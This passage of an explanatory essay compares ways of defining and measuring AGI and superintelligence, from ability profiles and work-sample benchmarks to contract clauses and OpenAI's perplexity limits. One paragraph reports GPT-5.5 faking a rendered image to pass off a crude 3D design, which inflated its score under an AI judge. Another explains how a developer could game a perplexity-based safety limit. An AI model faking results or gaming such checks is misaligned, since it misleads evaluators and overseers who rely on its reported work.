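A simpler objection to equal weights is that nothing in the theory of human intelligence implies that auditory processing matters exactly as much as reasoning. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics carried 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. If memory storage carried 30% and the other nine shared the rest, it would score 44%.

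Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, describe them as one of many reasonable options, and warn that the total could be misleading. They recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. Publishing the scores is better than any formula for combining them, because readers can then choose the weights and type of mean that suit their purpose.

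### A profile instead of a verdict

DeepMind's second framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), describes ten "cognitive faculties" but gives no total score. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as noticing an error. Executive functions include planning and resisting a habitual response. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the building blocks at once.

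The protocol has three stages. Evaluators first test the system on a wide range of tasks, each aimed at a particular faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and an independent party should check them. Evaluators should keep them private so that developers can't train on them. Evaluators then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of people. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). Finally, evaluators calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty and present the ten results as a profile, with an estimate of the uncertainty.

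Burnell and colleagues say that a system whose profile falls below the median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some ordinary tasks. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real settings. One at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from that. They don't name a profile at which a system becomes an AGI.

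Beating the median in all ten faculties is also much harder than being a typical person, because most people are below the median in at least one. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would beat the median in all ten. People who do well in one tend to do well in others, so the true share is larger, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be about one in eleven (assuming normally distributed scores). A system could therefore fall short of the second profile and still have a better set of abilities than most people.

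The profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, because good tests for much of the list didn't exist. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google announced the framework in March 2026 in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) and launched a public competition to build the missing tests.

The two frameworks that list abilities also differ over what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, including its built-in tools, and accept any method of remembering that works. They acknowledge that some cases are awkward. A system that looks up historical dates online, for example, shows that it can search, not that it knows history. *A Definition of AGI* regards such searches as another contortion. The adapter that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and condensed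 its history on ARC-AGI-3 might therefore count as part of its memory in the first framework and as a workaround for missing memory in the second.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

A short test can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits backwards is probably also good at other tasks that require keeping several things in mind. Psychologists know this from comparing people's scores on the test with their performance on other tasks. But a computer can reverse a million digits without being able to follow a complicated conversation, so the test doesn't show whether a computer has the broader ability it indicates in people.

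This is a question of what psychologists call construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Morris and colleagues warned that many tests designed for people may lack it when a machine takes them. Burnell and colleagues add that the division of human memory into short-term and long-term may not apply to AI systems. *A Definition of AGI* relies on such divisions, and its most striking result is a score of zero in one of them.

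The problem also affects the argument about averages. Fourati defends the stricter formulas partly with evidence that human abilities depend on one another, and that people with extreme imbalances are usually impaired. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, a combination that would hardly ever appear in human data. Studies of people can't establish how much such a gap matters in a machine. Someone would have to measure whether models with weak memory storage do worse at long projects.

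These totals also differ from what psychologists mean by general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that AI researchers have debated the term largely without reference to psychology's existing definition. The g factor comes from the way scores vary together across many people, whereas an AGI score is a sum of points for one machine. Researchers can look for a similar factor across many AI models, but a correlation could have other causes. According to *A Definition of AGI*, earlier studies found that models' capabilities are strongly correlated with the computing power used to train them, so a common factor might partly reflect developers' budgets.

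Human tests are still useful for machines. A model that can't remember an address from this morning can't do jobs that require remembering addresses, whatever the reason. It is fairly safe to infer a missing capability from a failed task, but much less safe to infer a broad ability from a passed test. Hendrycks and colleagues try to strengthen the second inference by telling evaluators to rephrase questions and to treat success on any one dataset as insufficient.

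### Who chose the abilities?

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that testing cannot settle what AGI is, because "intelligence" is partly a term of approval. Philosophers use the term "thick concepts" for concepts that both describe and evaluate. "Healthy," for example, describes a body's condition and implies that the condition is good. Anyone who defines a thick concept has to decide what is worth having, and the definition will contain that decision even if its author presents it as purely technical.

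The lists of abilities involve many such decisions. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts sixteen broad abilities in one standard account of CHC theory. *A Definition of AGI* omits six of them, all physical or sensory. It includes speed among its ten abilities, while Burnell and colleagues leave speed out because it depends partly on hardware. They treat social cognition as a separate faculty, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over several abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. That paper's sample questions on general knowledge cover the president of the United States and the Congress of Vienna, and a test for well-educated adults in Jakarta might use different ones. The examples are also all specific to English, which Hendrycks and colleagues list as a limitation.

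Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticize "Levels of AGI" in particular for presenting itself as a neutral common language. Its scale is meant to compare models, assess risks and measure progress, and they doubt that one scale can be best for all three. They also say the paper doesn't explain why it excludes physical tasks. That is a little unfair, since the paper notes that most definitions leave out physical tasks and that robots lag behind. But these are reasons of custom and convenience, and they don't show that thinking matters more than physical work such as cooking or nursing.

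More fundamentally, they object that nearly all definitions measure a single system by how well it achieves goals that someone else has set. A definition could instead measure how well people and machines solve problems together, or include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. Companies that aimed to meet those definitions would probably build different machines.

### Is an imperfect scale better than none?

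A consumer price index also depends on value judgments. Statisticians decide which goods go into the basket and how much each one counts, and no household buys exactly that basket. The index is still useful because the statisticians publish the contents, so a pensioner who spends more on heating can see why the official figure doesn't fit and calculate another. A published AGI scale has the same advantage over an undefined word. Two people who disagree about GPT-5's score of 57% can find out whether they differ over the weight given to memory or the marks given for vision, but they may have nothing to check if they disagree about whether it is "nearly an AGI".

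Publishing the scale in advance also limits cheating. Aguilera Briones credits *A Definition of AGI* with fixing its ten abilities before anyone tests a system, so that a developer can't pass by choosing only the ones its model is good at. The theory behind these abilities also predates the dispute about AI, though the weights and the adapted tests don't. But Aguilera Briones finds an important ambiguity in the definition, because it doesn't specify whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it. A machine that does every task, but only when asked, might score 100% and still be unable to run an office.

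The argument from usefulness has a limit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research on university rankings and other shared standards showing that institutions start to organise their work around a measure and then take it for granted. If investors began to reward a total score out of 100, developers would work on the ten listed abilities, and whatever the list omits would matter more than it does now. Publishing the whole profile would reduce this danger but not remove it.

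Either list of abilities is better than the term "AGI" alone for comparing models, provided that somebody keeps the results up to date, but neither is yet a good basis for deciding when a machine can take over a person's job. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to establish how a weakness in a given faculty affects real-world performance, and they advise anyone who plans to deploy a system to test it directly on the work it will do.

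## Can it be defined by the work it does?

Employers usually care more about whether the work gets done than about a worker's profile of abilities. OpenAI took the same view in its 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser description, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which a machine might fit without being able to hold down a job. The Charter's wording matters more, because a contract worth billions of dollars depended on it for several years.

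### What counts as most of the work?

Whether a system outperforms people at "most" work depends on whether we count jobs, wages or tasks. Suppose an economy employs 70 clerks at $30,000 a year and 30 surgeons at $150,000. A system that outperforms every clerk and no surgeon can do 70% of the jobs, but those jobs account for only 32% of wages. Now suppose a system outperforms people at four fifths of the tasks in every job but can't do the remaining fifth, which the job requires. It outperforms people at most tasks but can't do any job on its own.

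The Charter makes no exception for physical work. If cooking, nursing and bricklaying count, a company probably can't reach AGI without very good robots, whereas a definition limited to computer work wouldn't require robots. Like many definitions based on human performance, the Charter's also doesn't specify which people the system has to beat.

The Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous" but doesn't specify how often a person may step in. A lawyer who corrects every contract a model drafts may save most of her working day, but the model isn't doing her job on its own.

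### A share that shrinks with success

"Economically valuable" brings in prices, and prices change when machines take over the work. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of value, and a new system outperforms people at the work behind 60 of them. The system meets the definition. Competition then cuts the price of that work by 90%, while customers buy the same quantity of the same quality. The 60 units shrink to 6, the other 40 stay as they were, and the total is 46:

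6 ÷ 46 ≈ 13%

The system can do everything it could do before, but it no longer outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If customers bought ten times as much at the lower price, its share would return to 60%, so whether it meets the definition depends on demand as well as on its abilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, expect people to adapt in a way that has the same effect as the price drop. They expect workers to move to tasks that machines can't yet do as automated tasks lose value, which makes humans "a moving target".

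One remedy is to fix the basket of work, as statisticians do for a price index. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, apply this idea to a set of freelance projects. They calculate how far the cost of the whole set falls when a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable method for each project, human or AI, and call the result "autoflation":

autoflation = 1 − (cost with the cheapest acceptable methods ÷ cost with people only)

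In the example, the cost falls from 100 to 46, so autoflation is 54%. A definition of AGI could likewise use the work and prices of a stated year, and the system's share would stay at 60%.

A fixed basket goes out of date as new occupations appear. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that could do all of today's remote work, without having merely learned the test, would probably have the general skills to learn future jobs too. A calculator, by contrast, replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do their next jobs. The argument is plausible for a system that can do everything in the basket, but much less convincing for one that can do 60%, because the new jobs may resemble the 40% it can't do.

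### A property of the machine or of the world?

Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic objection is also that outperforming people at most valuable work is a property of "the state of the world". They argue that it depends at least as much on how organisations change, and on what people allow the machine to do, as on the machine itself. They agree that a machine that met the Charter definition would be important, but they consider it "a category error" to test a system in a laboratory and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs.

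Their example is medical research. If society refuses to let AI systems run large experiments on patients, no system can do a medical researcher's job, however capable it is. They also doubt that anyone can build a convincing imitation of a real workplace, so nobody would know whether a system could do most jobs until companies had tried it in most jobs, which they expect to take decades. They conclude that people can recognise AGI only in retrospect, which makes this definition of little use for planning.

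The medical example mixes ability with permission. A surgeon who moves abroad may have to stop operating until she gets a local licence, but she hasn't become worse at surgery. If "outperform" refers to ability, the Charter definition does concern the system, at least in part, and evaluators can test approximately whether a system meets it. Employers similarly can't see an applicant's next five years of work, so they set a work sample, a piece of the job done under observation. Two groups of researchers have built large work samples for AI.

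### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). From each, they selected the mostly digital occupations that contribute most to wages. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks that reflect their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quotation for a customer.

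For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work by a model and a professional. They may sometimes have guessed which was the model's, since xAI's Grok occasionally included its own name. The usual score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins or ties. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score when the benchmark launched, 47.6%. *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for that model.

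Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected individual commissions instead. They bought most of their 240 projects from freelancers as finished jobs, with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's work. One client wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's.

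The best system at launch, an AI agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates this update to July 2026 and gives 16.1% for Fable 5, but the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* also lists 15.8%.

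| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Written by experts for the test | Real projects, mostly from freelancers |
| Typical work | Research, writing, spreadsheets | Design, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Score of GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

GPT-5.5 can do most of the work in one sample and very little of the work in the other, although success in both means producing a result at least as good as a professional's. The kind of work probably explains more of this gap than the length of the freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that took people longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a comparison for the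 research institute Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point to a general weakness at tasks that involve images, sound and video.

Neither sample matches the mix of work in the economy. GDPval has 30 tasks for every occupation, regardless of how many people work in it. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a freelance platform. Its early results also differ depending on whether one counts projects or their dollar value. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but they were mostly cheap ones, worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 completed the same number of projects, but Sonnet's were worth about 50% more.

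The word "outperform" also matters, because it excludes ties. In February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval (50% wins and 21% ties) at its highest reasoning setting. They prefer the combined figure because some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's work. Someone who applied the Charter literally would use the 50%.

### How close is a sample to a job?

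In both tests, the system receives complete instructions and hands in its work once. Real workers have to find out what a client wants, ask colleagues, and notice when a request makes no sense. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions left out context. They also excluded tasks that require proprietary software, contact with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, teamwork and other work that involves dealing with the client. Brand and Burnham therefore think even very high scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions. They would expect people to spend less time doing tasks and more time delegating and checking them, as many programmers already do.

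This supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. A work sample can show that a system fails at ordinary commissions. Fable 5's score of 15.8% is good evidence that it can't replace most freelancers in these trades, but GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% on neatly packaged tasks is weaker evidence that it could replace an account manager.

The scores also depend on the time, tools and budget each model is given. For the latest Remote Labor Index results, each system had up to 24 hours, compared with one hour in the original tests, as well as more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the other models had $50. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore comes from better test conditions. Better models probably account for much of it, however, because Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after an earlier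 round of upgrades to the software and time limits.

Reliable marking takes a lot of expert time. Each comparison in GDPval took an expert more than an hour, and pairs of experts agreed only 71% of the time. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, GPT-5.5's score rose from 6.3% to 17.9%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, although its 3D model was crude. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, which today's AI agents still do poorly.

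The score tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* contain no GDPval result. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Astra on its own adaptation of GDPval and found it about 45 Elo points behind its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have put in less effort, but Artificial Analysis doesn't establish that this caused the lower score. The same model had nearly perfect results on ARC-AGI-3 with its more favourable harness, so learning unfamiliar games quickly is evidently a different achievement from producing good office work.

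Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, a benchmark from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, call it a mistake to select tasks by their share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where companies can profit most from the best models, such as chip design and cybersecurity, so they test those fields and deliberately omit government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. This selection may be more useful to an investor, but a system could master all of it and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

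### The clause in the Microsoft contract

Researchers can publish samples that give different results, but a contract needs one answer. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and got rights only to technology short of AGI. In the public description of its structure, OpenAI repeated the Charter definition of AGI, excluded any such system from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms, and gave its own board the power to determine when AGI had been achieved. The clause served OpenAI's mission because it was meant to keep the most powerful technology out of one investor's hands.

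It made the question decidable in the sense that a named body could answer it. This put Microsoft at a disadvantage, because the organisation that would regain control of its own technology was also the judge, and the Charter contained no test that Microsoft could use to challenge the decision.

In February 2024 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had become its opponent, asked a court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the suit that June, before the court had ruled on the question. A judge would have had to decide what "most" meant, whether physical work counted and how much supervision was allowed.

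The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had privately agreed on a financial test the year before. OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits, the maximum that its earliest investors could receive. Profits are far easier to measure than "most economically valuable work". But if the test concerned what the systems could earn, rather than what they had already earned, someone would have had to forecast it. Profit is also a poor measure of how general a system is. A single very profitable advertising product might pass, while a machine that could do any job might fail because rivals sold equally good ones and prices collapsed, as in the example of the shrinking share.

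In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Less now depended on the panel's decision, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products ran until 2032 and included models developed after AGI. But OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. The panel reduced the conflict of interest but didn't settle the definition. The announcement named no criteria, so experts who favoured different work samples could have reached opposite verdicts with large payments at stake.

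The companies removed the trigger in April 2026. Under the terms they announced, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said that the term AGI no longer has contractual force. That month OpenAI also published new principles, which put less emphasis on AGI than the Charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). OpenAI still uses the term in the new document, *Our principles*, where it says it expects to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further.

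The new payment terms depend on dates, so neither company can change what it owes by announcing AGI or denying it. In return, OpenAI gave up the protection that the 2019 clause was supposed to provide. If OpenAI builds a system in 2028 that outperforms people at most of the world's work, Microsoft will keep its licence to that system until 2032.

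## How would anyone know that a system is superintelligent?

OpenAI and Microsoft could replace AGI with calendar dates because a payment can fall due on any day. People who want to limit superintelligence can't use dates, since they want developers to stop at a certain level of ability, whenever they reach it. They have to specify that level and find a way to recognise it.

### Speed, numbers and quality

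The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation in many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as a person is smarter than a chimpanzee.

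A system can have one of these advantages without the others. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a good engineer, each thinking a hundred times as fast. In one year they do 100 million years of engineering. They are a speed superintelligence, at least in engineering, and if they can organise themselves they may also be a collective one. They could check every bridge design on file for faults. But if a problem requires an idea that no good engineer would have in a lifetime, the million copies might not have it either, and they would not be a quality superintelligence.

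In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played one game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. They had strong young players as advisers and played far better than their average member could have, but Kasparov won. Voting is a crude way to combine people's judgments, so a better-organised group might have beaten him. How much a million copies of an AI system can achieve likewise depends on how well they work together, which nobody can learn by testing one copy.

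Bostrom argued that each form could eventually invent the technology needed to create the other two. If so, the differences have little effect on what superintelligence could achieve in the long run, but they are very important to an inspector who has to decide whether the company with the million engineers has crossed a legal limit this year.

### Better than each person, or better than everyone together?

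In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably. The Statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

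"All humans" can mean each person separately or everyone together. Suppose 1,000 people each try the same 1,000 puzzles. The best of them solves 600, but different people solve different puzzles, so together they solve 950. A system that solves 800 beats every individual by a wide margin but does worse than the group. The ban would apply to this system under the first reading but not the second.

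OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) compares superintelligence with AGI instead of with people, so uncertainty about what AGI means also makes its definition of superintelligence uncertain.

| Source | Who or what the system must beat | By how much | At which tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Humans | Greatly | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Morris and colleagues | Every individual | Any margin | Most tasks on a list still to be chosen |
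| Statement on Superintelligence | "All humans" | Significantly | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues | Large groups of experts with the technology of 2010 | Any margin | Virtually everything |
| OpenAI in 2023 | AGI | Dramatically | Not specified |

The breadth of these definitions is a problem if they are used as a safety limit. A system that outclassed everyone at hacking and biology but was poor at managing people would fall short of "essentially all cognitive tasks", yet it could still be dangerous enough to justify a ban. The Statement's supporters could reply that a public appeal only has to convey what they oppose, and that lawmakers can draw the line later. That is reasonable, but lawmakers would then need to choose between the two readings and have a test.

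### Tests that still work above the human level

An examiner has to know the right answers, or at least recognise a good one. Both become harder when the system being tested is better than the examiner. Comparisons with people also don't show how far a system exceeds the best person. In Morris and colleagues' scheme, a system that barely beats the best person gets the same grade as one that is far better. The experts who marked GDPval often disagreed even about work at or near their own level. If a model drafted a contract with a precaution that no lawyer had thought of, some experts would probably mark it as a mistake.

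Something similar happened in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like an error to some professional commentators, and is now famous as a brilliant one. The commentators' opinion made no difference to the result, because the rules of Go determine who wins. Games therefore remain good tests above the human level. Machines can also play each other, which extends the scale upwards. On the Elo scale, a player who is d points stronger has an expected score of

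1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In games with Elo ratings, the difference in ratings measures how far a program is beyond people. A player with a 400-point lead is expected to score 91%. If one program is 400 points above the best person and a second is 400 above the first, the second should score about 99% against the person.

Proofs can also be used as a test, because checking a proof is often much easier than finding it. A simple computer program can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, even if no person could have discovered the argument. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses what they meant, and decide whether the theorem is worth having. Solving a famous open problem would allow a rough comparison with many people at once, since generations of mathematicians have tried and failed. A less famous problem may have remained open only because few people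 worked on it.

Anyone willing to wait for the outcome can score a prediction, whether or not they understand the forecaster's reasoning. But some events are partly random, and a superintelligence can't predict a fair coin toss better than anyone else. When chance dominates, a brilliant forecaster and a competent one may get nearly the same score.

Much of what Bostrom's definition covers can't be checked this way. Nobody can replay a diplomatic negotiation to find out whether other advice would have worked better. Strong results on games, proofs and predictions are weak evidence that a system is equally good at diplomacy when its abilities are as uneven as GPT-6 Astra's.

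### "Super Intelligence" in Washington

The US government adopted the term "super intelligence" in September 2026 without requiring any test for it. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. These promises concern companies "training and deploying frontier models", regardless of how their models compare with people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* says that "super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI.

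An executive order that Trump signed the same day confirms this. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the order, which directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and gives the new term the old one's legal definition. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that this definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which would seem to include email spam filters.

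The definition may change. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, Trump's science adviser has until late November to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence", and the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public. Only Congress can put a new definition into law. Until it does, a reader who finds the term in a federal document can't infer that the system it describes is better than people at anything.

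### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI still uses "superintelligence" in something like Bostrom's sense. In November 2026 it proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", arguing that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI thinks the criteria for the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the model.

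The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, which OpenAI calls "our closest approximation of model IQ", along with other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, made the case in detail in a separate post and published the company's scores, which AI companies usually keep secret.

### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To calculate perplexity, a tester looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, takes the negative logarithm, and averages the results over a long text:

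log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the correct token at three successive points. The negative natural logarithms are 0.105, 0.693 and 2.303, and their average is 1.034. Perplexity is e^1.034, or about 2.8, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Dividing 1 by 2.8 gives about 36%, the typical probability of the correct token. This is a geometric mean, so one confident mistake lowers it a lot.

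The conversion depends on the base of the logarithm. Pachocki treats perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, the quantity that developers minimise in training, and machine-learning software normally computes this with natural logarithms. On that assumption, OpenAI's figures correspond to these probabilities:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | New ability, according to Pachocki |
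|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | New results on open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next window | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

With base 2, the probabilities would be 50% for GPT-3.5 and 59% for the model at 0.76, but the order would be the same.

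The increase from 40% to 47% between GPT-4 and a model that solves open problems is larger than it looks, because the advantage multiplies with every token. Over a typical passage of 100 tokens, the later model gives the actual text about 3.3 million times the probability that GPT-4 does (e^(100 × 0.15)). Better prediction also allows better compression, since a good predictor can give short codes to likely tokens. A million tokens would take up about 164 kilobytes with GPT-4's predictions and 137 with the later model's.

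The test text is OpenAI's own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. To predict the next token of a program well, a model often has to work out what the program is supposed to do. This is one reason to think better prediction requires something like understanding, although a model can also predict better by learning the programmers' habits.

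### A scale that doesn't fill up

Benchmarks soon stop distinguishing between new models, as happened with the ARC-AGI series. The tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, can stay useful for longer, since a text that GPT-3.5 predicted badly can still separate the models of 2026. According to OpenAI, perplexity also tracks the main source of new abilities, which is pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Developers then use other methods to draw out what the model has learned.

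Pachocki also expects AI to speed up research on pretraining. His team had posed open mathematical problems to its models for more than a year before one suddenly began to solve them, and he thinks a similar burst of discoveries in deep learning could come as early as 2027. The resulting progress would show up in perplexity whether people or machines had the ideas. He wants developers to agree on a limit and on a concrete achievement in monitoring that would let them go beyond it. PYMNTS points out that he hasn't proposed a value for the first limit or a date.

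Pachocki lists four weaknesses himself. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't reflect advances made outside pretraining, particularly step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. And the lowest possible score is unknown, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable.

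The unknown floor makes it hard to choose a limit. If the floor is 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, the same step removes about a sixth. Researchers can estimate the floor by extrapolating from the scores of ever larger models, but the result may reflect the limits of that type of model instead of the randomness in the text. Pachocki expects gains in the score to look smaller near the floor while each one brings a larger increase in intelligence. Equal steps on the scale would represent increasingly unequal gains in intelligence, although the scale would not saturate as a benchmark does.

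### Two models with the same score

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The two models are very different in use, and *A Definition of AGI* gave even GPT-5, released between them, about twice GPT-4's total score. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and from training after pretraining. Pretraining improved rapidly again only from GPT-5.3 onwards.

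Someone who shares Pachocki's view could answer that GPT-4 already contained the ability to reason, and OpenAI later learned to draw it out. Perplexity would then measure a model's potential, which a safety rule could sensibly limit. But the rule would have to account for everything developers might later draw out of a model, and GPT-4's history suggests this can be a great deal. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have permitted almost all the progress that followed until late 2025.

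Part of the plateau could also be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries more generally that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts that, but considers it possible.

### Comparing one laboratory with another

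A tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces makes each piece easier to predict. Suppose one laboratory's tokenizer divides a line of code into 10 tokens and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.90, while another's divides the same line into 12 tokens and its model has 0.75. The second model looks better by as much as the mathematics model looks better than GPT-4. Yet both have the same total:

10 × 0.90 = 12 × 0.75 = 9

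*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrected the scores of a range of models for this effect, and some changed by more than 20%. A perplexity change of that size is also larger than the published difference between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76.

Testers can remove this problem by dividing the total by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests such a measure in a comment reproduced in thezvi. Microsoft could already compare its model directly with OpenAI's because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test text. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Few other companies are likely to get access to OpenAI's code, so they would need a shared text that all of them kept out of their training data.

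A safety limit would also reverse the usual incentive to cheat. Companies train on material similar to a benchmark to get a high score, but a company trying to stay within a limit based on perplexity would benefit from a worse one. It could leave most computer code out of its training data, score badly on a test made of code, and still build a very capable model for biology. Pachocki acknowledges that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on, which is a harmless version of the same problem. Testing models on texts from several fields would make this kind of cheating harder.

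### Does perplexity show how far a model is beyond people?

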